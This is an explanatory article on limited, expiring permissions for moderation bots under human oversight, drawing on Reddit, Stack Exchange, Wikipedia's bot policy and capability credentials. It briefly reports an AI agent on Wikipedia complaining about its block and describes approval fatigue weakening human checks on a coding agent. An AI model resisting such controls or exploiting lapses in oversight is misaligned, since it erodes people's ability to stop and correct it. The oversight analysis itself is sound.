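# Limited automated enforcement by bots on shared platforms under human oversight

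## Why platforms let bots enforce rules

A shared platform is an online service where many people post in the same space, such as Wikipedia, the chat network Discord, the discussion site Reddit, or social networks like Facebook and TikTok. All of these platforms have rules about what people may post, and they use software to enforce some of them by removing posts or blocking accounts. A program that can remove a thousand advertisements in a minute can remove harmless posts just as fast, so its power needs limits. One way to limit it is to have a trusted person confirm that a particular enforcement action is right, then let a bot repeat that action on matching cases, at a limited rate and for a limited time, while someone stays answerable for the result.

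### Who makes the rules

At TikTok and Facebook, the company writes the rules, and its staff and software enforce them. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors write most of the rules. Reddit combines the two approaches. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing to the state of California, describes a sitewide Content Policy, which the company's safety teams enforce, and beneath it a separate set of rules for each community, or "subreddit". The volunteers who create and look after a community, whom Reddit calls moderators, write and enforce its rules.

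This division of labour developed gradually. *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) traces how Reddit opened in 2005 with hardly any regulation, added volunteer moderators in 2008, and made AutoModerator, until then an outside program, part of the site in 2015. Around that time, nearly a hundred thousand volunteers were helping to run its communities.

### What enforcement consists of

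An enforcement action is any step that a platform or its moderators take against content or an account under the rules. Some actions are much harder to undo than others, which matters a good deal when software carries them out. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, published counts of the actions taken on its own user forum in 2025. The table lists each kind of action with its count, ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

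| Action | Effect | What undoing it takes | Count on the Discourse forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells someone that a post broke a rule | Withdrawing the warning | 35 |
| Hiding a post | Keeps the post in place but out of view | Making it visible again, though the discussion may have moved on | 1,289 |
| Removing a post, or reverting an edit on a wiki | Takes the content off the page | Restoring a stored copy, if one exists | 1,507 |
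| Suspending or blocking an account | Stops the account from posting, for a time or indefinitely | Lifting the block; the lost days do not come back | 19 |
| Banning a person or deleting an account | Shuts the person out, or erases the account | A request from someone who can no longer post, and perhaps a lost history | 1,526 accounts deleted |

The forum deleted about 80 accounts for every one it suspended. Spam probably explains most of that gap, since a moderator has little reason to give an advertiser's throwaway account a second chance.

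Actions against accounts also affect more content than actions against single posts. YouTube closed 2.73 million channels between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. Closing a channel takes down everything on it, so these closures removed 86.68 million videos, about 32 per channel. A channel closed by mistake therefore loses all its videos instead of just one.

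### Tools, bots and agents

Some moderation software only advises, by giving a score or raising a flag, and a person decides what to do. For example, the program that Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) built for Wikipedia in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* estimates whether a new account belongs to somebody the site has already banned, and a moderator decides whether to ban the account.

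A bot acts on its own, under rules that people set in advance. AutoModerator is the standard example. A community's moderators specify a condition, such as a link to a certain website, and an action, such as removal, and the bot applies this rule to everything submitted. The condition may use a statistical model that scores each post for likely spam. The program is still a bot in this sense if a given score always leads to the same preset action.

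An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. An agent told to keep spam off a page might look through an account's history, write to its owner and then ask for a block, though nobody specified those steps. In practice, advisory tools, bots and agents differ in what a human has approved. The user of an advisory tool approves each action. The person who sets up a bot approves a rule, which they can reread later to see what it covers, while the person who starts an agent may have approved little more than its goal.

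### The same decision, many times over

Much of moderators' work is repetitive. Spam, deceptive practices and scams accounted for 84.5% of the channels that YouTube closed in the second quarter of 2026, Business Standard reports. YouTube also removed nearly 1.55 billion comments in those three months, and automated systems detected 99.9% of them first. Reddit's systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). A spammer typically sends one message from many accounts, so a moderator who reviews every copy makes the same decision each time.

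Banned users also come back by opening new accounts, which is called ban evasion. This is easy wherever accounts are free and require no proof of identity. Niverthi and colleagues measured ban evasion on Wikipedia. They started with 19,395 groups of accounts that the site had identified and banned by March 2021, each group run by a single user, and merged the groups that overlapped. They then found 32,661 pairs in which one account was opened after the other was banned and was later banned too. To avoid counting the same evaders repeatedly, they analysed only the first pair in each group, which left 8,551 pairs.

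The two totals imply an average of nearly four evasions for each group that had any. They cover only the evaders Wikipedia caught. According to Reddit's own statistics, which the study cites, its moderators identify just 10% of evaders.

Catching people who evade bans takes patience. Accounts whose owners later evaded a ban had been active for a median of about 18 days and 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other malicious accounts. The new account often has a similar name to the old one and edits similar pages, so a moderator who suspects ban evasion has to compare the two histories by hand and repeat the work for each new account.

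Software can shorten that search. The detector that Niverthi and colleagues trained for newly opened accounts would score a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen innocent newcomer about 85% of the time. Its scores help a moderator decide where to look first, but they are a poor basis for automatic bans. Innocent newcomers far outnumber evaders on a live site, so even a modest error rate would get many of them wrongly banned. Verma (2022), in a summary of the work under the same title, adds that some evaders were wrongly banned and mean no harm, and recommends that such tools supplement human moderators.

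### How much of Reddit's moderation bots do

Moderation logs are usually private, which makes bots' share of moderation hard to measure. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) uses logs from 340 communities that had chosen to publish them, with up to 500 recent entries from each, dating from mid-July to mid-October 2019. Bots carried out 24.3% of the 36,514 logged actions, but about 46% of the removals (6,792 of 14,878). Roughly three quarters of the bots' actions were removals, whereas most of the actions people took were not.

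The share across all of Reddit was probably higher even then. Half of these communities had only about two users online at a time, and the 500-entry limit cut short the records of the busiest ones, where bots made a larger share of the removals. Communities also differ greatly. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), another analysis of moderation logs, includes one community in which AutoModerator made 0.90 removals per comment submitted.

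*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 600 million comments from AutoModerator since July 2015, and finds that it is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the data combined, a collection of nearly 3,400 accounts. Many of these comments are reminders of the rules, so the total reflects how present the bot is but is a poor measure of how much it removes. Reddit is also testing a newer AI-powered moderation tool, Rules Hub, and widened the test in August 2026, according to *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026).

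Bots have not made human moderators redundant. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 107,006 Reddit communities and found that the number of removed comments grows as *N*^1.16, where *N* is the number of active users. For comments by bots, the exponent was about 0.98, statistically indistinguishable from 1. A community ten times the size of another therefore has about fourteen times as many removed comments, but only nine or ten times as many bot comments. They suggest that bots can handle only what someone has written down as a rule, while large communities keep producing cases nobody foresaw. Bot comments are an imperfect measure of bot enforcement, since a bot can remove a post without leaving a comment. But the explanation is consistent with *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), which notes that moderators often review what AutoModerator has removed or flagged and deal with the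 complaints.

### False positives and appeals

Suppose a music forum is flooded with ads for a fake ticket shop. A moderator removes one and sets a bot to remove every later post that contains the shop's web address. The bot removes two hundred ads, along with a post from a member who included the address to warn others that the shop took her money. Her post broke no rule, so its removal is a false positive. She appeals, asking for somebody to review the decision, and a moderator reads the post and restores it. If she had left the forum instead of appealing, its records would show 201 removals by the bot and no sign of a mistake.

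Two numbers describe errors of this kind, and they can give very different impressions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a second measure, an estimated count of the harmless items that its software or its reviewers took down. The link between them is simple:

false positives = removals × (1 − precision)

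At 99% precision, one in every 100 removals is a mistake. A forum that removes 100 posts a day therefore wrongly removes one of them, while a platform that removes a million wrongly removes 10,000.

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. At that upper limit, there would be 100 million mistakes for every hundred billion items, though the true number is lower. Mistakes also make up a larger share of removals than of all items. Meta removed less than 1% of all items, so if both percentages were at their upper limits, one removal in ten would have been wrong.

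According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item on TikTok's enforcement report, TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published in the second quarter of 2026, and automated systems were responsible for 97.4% of the removals. TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals. That is roughly one for every 6,700 videos published, but about 69,000 a day.

Appeals reveal only some enforcement errors, because many people never appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That figure is not the error rate for all decisions, which could be much lower, because people who believe they were in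 the right are presumably the most likely to appeal. The right also covers "shadow bans", in which a platform quietly limits who can see a post or an account. Shadow bans are easy to reverse, but the people affected may not know there is anything to appeal.

A bot's precision can also fall when violations become rarer, even if the bot itself doesn't change. Suppose a bot on a forum with 10,000 posts a day catches all spam but wrongly removes one in every thousand harmless posts. During a wave of 100 spam posts a day, it makes 100 correct removals and about ten mistakes. When spam drops to ten posts a day, it still makes about ten mistakes, so half of its removals are wrong. Because a rule that helped during the wave may later do as much harm as good, there is reason to put an end date on a bot's permission as well as a limit on its speed.

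Anyone who lets a bot enforce rules therefore has to establish who confirmed that the action was right and whether that person looked at an actual case. They also have to settle which later cases the bot may treat as the same, how fast it may act, when its permission expires, and who must fix the mistake when it removes the wrong post or blocks the wrong person.

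## How a limited permission to repeat an action works

A limited permission to repeat an enforcement action, here called a *grant*, begins when a trusted person decides that the action is right in one particular case. That decision is the *confirmation*. The grant's *scope* is the test for which later cases count as the same. No platform rule or bot approval appears to set out such a permission in full, but its parts exist separately, some in moderation software and others in computer security.

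### The closest working system

The closest example of such a permission comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. In September 2025, Stack Exchange announced software that would delete a new post if it "looks very similar to content we've recently removed for being spam" (Stack Exchange, 2025).

Users supply the examples of spam that the software uses. Anyone with 15 reputation points on a site can flag a post as spam, and four spam flags delete it, according to Stack Exchange's *What does it mean if my post was deleted*. The software keeps the 100 most recent spam posts from each site and the 500 most recent from the whole network. It compares every new post with them, and checks again whenever the author edits the post. If the match is nearly exact, it deletes the post without human review. If the match is weaker, it adds one spam flag,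 which counts towards the four.

The company tried this on Super User for a week in October 2025 and then switched it on across the Stack Exchange network. During the trial, Super User deleted 57 spam posts. The software deleted seven by itself and flagged another 12, along with one harmless post. The company also scored posts on all Stack Exchange sites without acting on the scores. Out of about 590 spam posts, the software would have deleted 34 and flagged 66. It would also have flagged 33 harmless posts but deleted none. That is encouraging, though software that gets as many as 8% of its deletions wrong could still make 34 correct ones in a row. Stack Overflow (2026) credits the system with halving the time that spam stays up.

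This differs from a full grant in several ways. The four people who flag a post judge only that post, and may not know that software will reuse their decision. An example stops counting when newer spam pushes it out of the pool, so how long it lasts depends on how much spam arrives. At 57 spam posts a week, an example on Super User would last about 12 days. Stack Exchange's published description also includes no limit on how many posts the software may delete based on one example.

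A post can even be deleted without anyone having read it. Volunteers run a separate bot, SmokeDetector, which casts up to three automatic flags on a post in ordinary high-confidence cases. One more flag from the company's software makes four, which is enough to delete the post. When a user pointed this out, Stack Exchange staff replied that they had discussed it and were comfortable with the result. If such a post then entered the pool, it would become an example for further deletions, and no human would have decided on any of them. A grant avoids this by requiring a named person to look at the case that opens it.

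Some 2026 proposals for AI systems start from a similar idea but leave out the confirmed case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes an "action envelope" in which an accountable person decides in advance which kinds of action a machine may take at speed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes "delegation envelopes". An agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and beyond it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. In both proposals, people approve a rule, which is harder to check than a single case, where the moderator has an actual post to read.

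### From proposal to revocation

On the music forum from earlier, where spammers are advertising a fake ticket shop, a grant for removing the ads might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the grant | Music forum |
|---|---|
| Confirmed case | One ad, which a named moderator read and removed |
| Action | Removing posts, with no power to block accounts |
| Scope | New posts that contain the shop's web address and come from accounts less than a week old |
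| Rate cap | 60 removals an hour |
| Total cap | 100 removals |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the confirmation |
| Who answers for it | The moderator for the decision, the bot's operator for carrying it out correctly |

The process starts with a proposal, which a moderator may write or the bot may draft after detecting a cluster of similar posts. Either way, the moderator should see which existing posts the scope would have matched. Reddit's Rules Hub already lets moderators test a rule on older posts before they switch it on, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). On the music forum, such a test might find the post by the member who shared the shop's address to warn others. The moderator could then add the condition about new accounts, which would exempt that member if she joined long ago.

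By confirming, the moderator therefore judges both that this ad broke the rules and that the scope picks out other posts that break them in the same way. They can easily be right about the ad but wrong about the scope.

The bot then checks each new post and removes it only if the grant is still in force, the post fits the scope, and the bot has reached neither cap. Otherwise it leaves the post up or sends it to a moderator. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would allow automatic action only where the organisation can reverse it within a tolerable time. By that test, a grant could cover hiding or removing posts, but deleting accounts would need a person each time.

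Each removal goes into a log with the time, the post and the grant that allowed it. If a grant turns out to be faulty, moderators can use the log to find and restore everything the bot removed under it. Stack Exchange gives its moderators a dashboard of automatically flagged posts that labels deletions a moderator has overturned. Each post's history lists the earlier spam it resembled.

Stack Exchange puts a notice on each automatically deleted post that gives the reason and explains how to ask a moderator to review it. On the social network Bluesky, people can appeal every enforcement action, and a successful appeal restores the account's standing, according to Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process*. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputed moderation decisions on Reddit, finds that when a bot and a person disagree, the bot has usually removed something that a human moderator then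 restores. When a bot acts under a grant, a successful appeal also casts doubt on the other removals under that grant, because they all rest on the same confirmation.

The grant ends after 24 hours or 100 removals, whichever comes first, unless a moderator renews it. Rules without an end date can stay in force for a long time. Android Authority jokes that a community's AutoModerator rules may be years old and written by someone who has since vanished. Platforms rushed to adopt automated moderation early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and six years later *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) treats it as permanent.

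Any moderator can revoke the grant early. When no moderator is online, a circuit breaker can revoke it by stopping the bot automatically if, for instance, too many appeals succeed.

### How wide to draw the scope

The narrowest scope covers one account or one exact text. It rarely affects innocent people, but a spammer can evade it by opening another account or changing a word. A broad scope, such as "accounts that behave like this one", is harder to evade but affects more innocent people.

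Stack Exchange has tried several widths. It used to block posts by means of a list of words and patterns, which engineers had to keep updating. That list handled phone numbers badly, because scammers post them but so do programmers who ask how to check that a phone number is valid. The newer software turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar posts get vectors pointing in similar directions. It then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

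similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the posts have little in common. A threshold on this number sets the scope, and lowering the threshold widens the scope. Stack Exchange can adjust the thresholds for each site.

In December 2025 the company added a much broader statistical model on Super User, which it had trained on several years of deleted spam. The model later flagged 80% of all spam on that site, according to Stack Exchange's *Should Stack Overflow use machine learning to flag spam automatically?*. The similarity check had caught only a third in its own trial there. In an earlier count of 50 spam posts on Super User after the model went live, the two methods together caught 38, and Stack Exchange attributes only three of those to the similarity check. They also flagged two harmless posts.

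Most spam is not a close copy of recent spam, so narrow grants will miss it. But if a bot relies on a model trained on years of deletions, nobody can identify which decision it is repeating, and it is hard to say who confirmed what. It is therefore sensible to let a bot remove near-copies under a grant and only flag other suspected spam for a person to review. This fits the principle in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, that a system should have less authority as its evidence gets weaker.

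### Tricking the bot

A carelessly drawn scope also lets outsiders steer the bot. A "confused deputy" is a program that has powers its user lacks, and that the user tricks into misusing them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write in a protected directory so that it could store statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote over it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using the user's authority or its own.

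Something similar could happen on the music forum. A spammer who has no power to remove a rival promoter's announcements can copy one, add an ad and post it. A moderator rightly removes the post. If the bot's permission covers "posts that resemble this one", the bot will also remove the rival's genuine announcements, and the spammer will have used the moderator's authority to take them down.

Hardy's remedy is a "capability", a token that both identifies one thing and carries the permission to act on it. To make a grant work this way, the moderator marks the feature that makes the post spam, such as the shop's address, instead of giving the bot the whole post as a template. The bot must also name the grant it is using each time it acts. A bot with one grant to block a certain account and another to remove a certain text could not combine them to block everyone who posts that text.

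Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a digital credential that could enforce such restrictions. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, or "caveats", such as an end time. Anyone who holds it can add a caveat, but nobody can take one off. This works through a chain of signatures. The platform starts with a secret key *k* and computes a first signature from the credential's identifier. Each new caveat then goes through the same function, HMAC, with the previous signature as the key:

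s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon includes only the latest signature. HMAC is practically impossible to reverse, so a holder cannot recover an earlier signature and remove a caveat. The platform knows *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that every caveat holds. A moderator could take a credential for removing posts, add the ticket shop's address and an end time as caveats, and give it to the bot, which could add more caveats but not remove any.

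Designers of AI agents have adopted the idea. In *CAPMAS* (2026), an agent copies its macaroon and adds restrictions before it passes part of a task to another agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives each power its own time limit, so a bot's power to block accounts could expire before its power to remove posts. Macaroons are less useful for capping the total number of posts a bot removes, which the platform would have to count itself. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival format, argues that simple caveats cannot express limits such as budgets.

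### The arithmetic of a wrong confirmation

Suppose that matching cases arrive steadily at λ an hour. The bot may take at most *r* actions an hour and *K* in total, and the grant expires after *T* hours. The number of repeats, *N*, then has an upper limit:

N ≤ min(K, rT, λT)

Now let *p* be the chance that the confirmation was wrong, in which case every repeat is wrong too. If the confirmation was right, each repeat still has a chance *q* of hitting the wrong target. On average, the number of wrongful actions is:

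N × (p + (1 − p)q)

In an invented example, the music forum receives 40 ads an hour, and the caps and expiry are those in the table above. If 2% of confirmations are wrong, and 0.5% of repeats miss their target even when the confirmation is correct, the three limits allow 100, 1,440 and 960 actions. The lowest is the total cap of 100, which the bot reaches after two and a half hours. On average, 100 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005), or about 2.5, of those actions are wrongful. Without limits, the bot would handle 28,800 cases in thirty days and take about 717 wrongful actions.

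The average of 2.5 mistakes per grant is misleading, because the forum will almost never see a result near it. The confirmation is right 98% of the time, and the bot then makes about half a mistake per grant. The other 2% of the time, the confirmation is wrong and the bot wrongly removes 100 posts. These rare cases account for four fifths of the average. Without limits, a wrong confirmation would be just as likely but would apply to all 28,800 posts.

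The comparison between 2.5 and 717 also makes the grant look better than it is, because the limited bot handles far fewer cases. If moderators opened 288 grants in a row to cover the whole month, the average would again be about 717, but the mistakes would be distributed differently. The forum would almost certainly see some wrong confirmations, probably around six, each affecting 100 posts, but it would avoid a small risk of getting everything wrong for a month. Moderators would also have 287 chances to notice a problem and stop.

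Appeals can cut the damage further. If one in ten wronged members appeals, the first appeal comes after about ten wrongful removals, fifteen minutes into the grant. If a moderator takes an hour to read it and revoke the grant, the bot removes another 40 posts, for a total of about 50. The total cap limits the damage when nobody appeals or when appeals sit unread overnight.

In this example, *p* matters much more than *q*, so checking the confirmation prevents more wrongful actions than refining the match. If two moderators must agree and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%, and the average number of wrongful actions per grant falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. Moderators who share a forum's habits will often make the same mistake, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

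### What the limits cost moderators

Forty cases an hour is 960 a day. With a total cap of 100 repeats, each confirmation settles 101 cases, including the one the moderator decided, so the forum needs about ten confirmations a day.

| Total cap | Confirmations a day | Decisions saved | Wrongful repeats if one confirmation is wrong and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 91% | 10 |
| 50 | 19 | 98% | 50 |
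| 100 | 10 | 99% | 100 |
| 500 | 2 | 99.8% | 500 |

A low cap achieves most of the possible reduction in moderators' decisions. Raising the cap from 100 to 500 spares them about eight more decisions a day and makes the worst case five times as bad.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes the same pattern in networked computers that must keep their local copies of files current. A computer holding a copy gets a lease, a right that expires automatically. For a fixed term, such as ten seconds, the server won't change the file without the holder's approval. If the holder crashes, the server can change the file once the lease ends. If a bot's permission has an expiry date, it likewise lapses even when the moderator has quit or the platform has lost contact with the bot's operator.

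Short leases need frequent renewal, but each renewal covers 1 + *Rt* uses of the file, where *R* is the number of uses per second and *t* is the term in seconds. At the 0.864 uses per second that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease covers nearly ten uses. It cut the traffic needed to keep copies current by 90%, and a lease that never ended would have reduced the server's total traffic by only a few per cent more. The comparison is limited because a computer renews a lease in milliseconds, whereas a moderator has to read and think first.

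A grant for 100 removals lasts two and a half hours at this pace, so a moderator must be available around the clock to give ten confirmations a day. If the moderators are all asleep for eight hours, 320 ads arrive, the bot removes 100 of them, and the other 220 stay up until morning. The forum could allow a higher cap at night for a milder action, such as hiding posts until a moderator has seen them.

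### Can offenders wait out the expiry?

A user raised a similar objection under Stack Exchange's announcement, saying that a spammer could post slowly enough to avoid matching any of the 100 stored examples. Someone replied that this would leave the site no worse off than before, and that its real problem was waves of hundreds of posts an hour, which mattered far more than a spammer who posted once a month.

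The reply is persuasive for spam, because a spammer who waits for a 24-hour grant to expire before posting again gets out about one ad a day instead of 960. The reply is weaker for harassment, where one message a day to the same person can do serious harm. Ban evaders can also be patient, as the Wikipedia data showed. After the grant expires, the bot could keep the old scope and use it only to alert a moderator, who then decides whether to open a new grant. The offender would then gain only a short delay by waiting.

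Flooding a forum works better for a spammer than waiting. If ads arrive at 200 an hour, a bot with a rate cap of 60 leaves 140 of them up in the first hour and reaches its total cap 40 minutes later. The limits that protect innocent members also help the spammer. A forum has to alert its moderators before a grant runs out and accept that some spam will stay visible until one of them responds.

### Does renewal become a reflex?

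If moderators renew grants without looking, the 288 separate grants in effect become one again, and a single wrong decision at the start can spoil the whole month. There is good reason to worry about this. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. On its own, that figure is weak evidence that users approve without looking, since most of the commands are probably safe.

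In a more telling test, testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website that reported Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more approval requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the tool proposes. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions that come up less often.

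That is a reason to avoid very small caps, since 87 confirmations a day would encourage the same habit. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension for AI agents. Frequent requests tire people out and lead them to give broad, lasting approval, while rare requests leave old permissions in force after circumstances have changed.

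To renew the permission, a moderator could read a few of the posts the bot has removed and confirm one of them afresh, rather than just pressing "extend". If the original confirmation was wrong, all of those removals are mistakes, so even a small sample gives an attentive moderator a good chance of noticing. Occasional mistakes are much harder to find this way. When 0.5% of removals are wrong, a random sample of ten contains a mistake only about 5% of the time, so the forum will mostly have to learn of them from appeals.

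## Wikipedia's rules for bots that enforce

English Wikipedia approves bots task by task. The operator has to explain in public what the bot will do and show that it works, but nobody has to confirm a first case, as someone must under a grant. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy applies to any program that edits pages or takes other logged actions without a human deciding each one, whether it repairs links or blocks accounts.

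### How a bot gets approval

The operator files a separate request for each task. The request describes the task precisely, gives the bot's running times and speed, and links to discussions where other editors supported the idea. The operator should be in good standing and have experience with the kind of work the bot will do.

The Bot Approvals Group decides the request. Its members are volunteers who have written and run bots, and the community approves each of them after a week of public discussion. A member usually allows a short trial first. The operator checks every edit the bot makes during the trial and repairs any mistakes, while other editors comment. If problems come up, the group can extend the trial. It can also approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, especially for operators it trusts.

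After approval, a bureaucrat (a user who can assign special rights) marks the account as a bot. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes, which many editors watch for vandalism. The bot therefore gets less scrutiny at full scale than it did during the trial.

The approval covers only the task in the request, with some room for interpretation. A bot that archives one group's discussions may start archiving them sooner, but its operator should probably ask again before it archives another group's. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs new approval to remove deleted files. The approval limits the bot as the scope of a grant would, except that people have to judge whether the bot has stayed within it.

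Under Wikipedia's bot policy, unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, because their operators can rarely foresee every false positive. The policy allows an exception if the operator can show that there will be no false positives, for example by running the bot once on a complete list of changes. It also allows an exception if the community agrees to let the bot run unsupervised, such as a bot that reverts vandalism with an error rate the community has accepted.

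Editors can ask on a public noticeboard for any bot's approval to be reviewed, which may lead to new conditions or revocation. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence, which you need however well you drive and which doesn't entitle you to speed.

### Bots that act on another user's direction

Some bots act when another user tells them to. Under the policy, these bots should preferably use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act from a user's account with that user's permission. The edit then appears under the name of the user who requested it. The bot may use its own account instead, particularly if the action requires special powers, but only if it meets conditions on disclosure, verification and competence.

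Disclosure means that the public can see who directed the action, usually through a link to that user in the edit summary, the short note attached to each edit. Verification means that the bot can reliably check who is directing it, for example through a Wikipedia login or a strong password. Sensitive actions may require something stronger. Competence means that the user has the skill and knowledge to stay within what the community has agreed.

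This is the closest written rule on Wikipedia to a trusted person's confirmation. If the music forum adopted it, each removal would carry the name of the moderator who had confirmed the original ad, and a spammer could not open a grant by pretending to be that moderator. But the policy is written for a user who directs a bot to make "an edit or other action". It does not address a single direction that leads to hundreds of actions, so it sets no cap or expiry for them.

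The policy also does not require the directing user to hold the power that the bot will use. If an adminbot, a bot with administrator powers, accepted directions from any competent editor, an editor who cannot block accounts could have it block one, which would recreate the confused deputy problem. A bot that enforces rules should probably take directions only from people who could take the same action themselves.

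Operators may also let other people control a bot through a wiki page. The bot reads the page before it acts, and a change to the page can switch it off or alter its settings. Administrators can protect the page so that only certain users may edit it. The operator remains responsible for all the bot's edits, whoever changes the settings. This differs from the forum example, where the moderator was responsible for the decision and the operator only for carrying it out. Wikipedia's rule makes it clear whom to ask for repairs, but it also gives the operator good reason to be careful about who controls the bot.

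### Speed, quantity and lapse

By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless its approval explicitly allows more. That is 1,200 an hour, twenty times the rate cap in the forum's grant. Operators should also run their bots slowly enough for people to review the edits, but the policy exempts the most urgent tasks and gives reverting vandalism as an example of work that needs to be fast. This limit is therefore least likely to apply to enforcement bots.

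A speed limit on a bot helps little when nobody is watching. In a 2008 complaint on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), an editor describes checking a watchlist one morning and finding that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Its rate of about eight edits a minute was less than half of today's customary limit. The editor proposed a limit of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits, but at that speed the bot would still have made 600 edits in those two hours.

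Someone replied that the speed was unimportant because trials typically stop after 50 or 100 edits. Such a cap would have limited the damage even if no one had been watching. But the policy sets no general cap on edits after approval, and a short trial can miss uncommon errors. A bot that gets 3% of its edits wrong has about a one-in-twenty chance of making 100 edits without a mistake, and it would then make about 3,000 mistakes in its next 100,000 edits.

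Approval has no fixed end date. It lapses only if the bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years, and then only after a week's notice. The operator then needs to file a new request to run the bot again. This rule removes abandoned permissions, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider a bot that is still running. A bot could in principle keep its approval for years after its operator had left, because its own edits would count as activity. The operator's duty to answer questions would give other editors grounds to stop the bot, but they would first have to notice that the operator had gone.

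People can also fail to notice that a bot has stopped. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, listed nine language editions with volunteer-run anti-vandalism bots. The discussion of that list in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* showed that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and that the Portuguese one appeared to have been idle since 2020. These editions have their own bot rules but, like English Wikipedia, they rely on individual volunteers.

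### What the operator must do

Each bot should have its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and the bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. Operators don't have to give their legal names. Wikipedia can hold a pseudonymous operator responsible because the operator stands to lose their account's history, its reputation and any special rights it has.

Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for repairing any damage that a faulty bot causes. Without this rule, if a bot repeated a mistake on hundreds of pages, the editors of those pages would have to find and fix it themselves.

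Operators must also respond promptly and politely to questions, normally on Wikipedia itself. They may offer email or an outside site only in addition, because email can reveal who is writing and an outside site may require another account. They must not reply from the bot's account.

An editor who spots a minor fault should write to the operator. If the fault is serious, the editor can use the stop button that many bots have on their user page. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor can ask an administrator to block the bot. Both methods rely on a person to stop the bot, and the bot in the 2008 complaint ran for two hours before the editor who reported it saw the damage.

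As of April 2024, Wikipedia's blocking policy lets any administrator block a bot without warning, usually indefinitely, if it runs without approval or breaks the terms of its approval. AI agents can be blocked too, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one that complained about its block in 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a guideline that would have barred the agent from writing articles with a language model even if it had been approved.

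Operators can't escape these rules by claiming to have approved each edit by hand. If fast, large-scale editing causes errors that an attentive person would have avoided, the editor must stop or risk a block, whether or not any software was involved.

### Extra conditions for adminbots

Administrators can block accounts and delete pages, so a faulty adminbot (a bot with administrator rights) can do much more damage than a bot that only edits. An adminbot's operator must already be an administrator, so the bot never holds powers that the community has refused its operator. If the operator loses administrator rights, the bot loses them at the same time, unless the operator gave them up voluntarily and without controversy.

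Before filing the request, the operator has to win community support for the task on a noticeboard that many editors read, because small groups on quiet pages have often approved bots that a wider group later objected to. The Bot Approvals Group then examines how the bot works. The policy recommends publishing the code, and an operator who keeps it private must still show it to any administrator or member of the group who asks. Where practical, the operator does a dry run, in which the bot has no administrator powers and its decisions have no effect. If a dry run isn't practical, the bot can run from the operator's main account, with its actions clearly labelled.

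Before granting the powers, a bureaucrat makes a final check of whether enough people knew about the discussion and whether they agreed. The operator must then watch the bot closely, particularly after changing its code, and shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Neglecting an adminbot counts as misuse of administrator tools.

That last rule is much stricter than the circuit breaker in the forum example, which tripped only after several successful appeals. It suits actions that are hard to undo. But when a bot blocks newcomers, its errors may go unnoticed because some of the people it blocks will leave without complaining.

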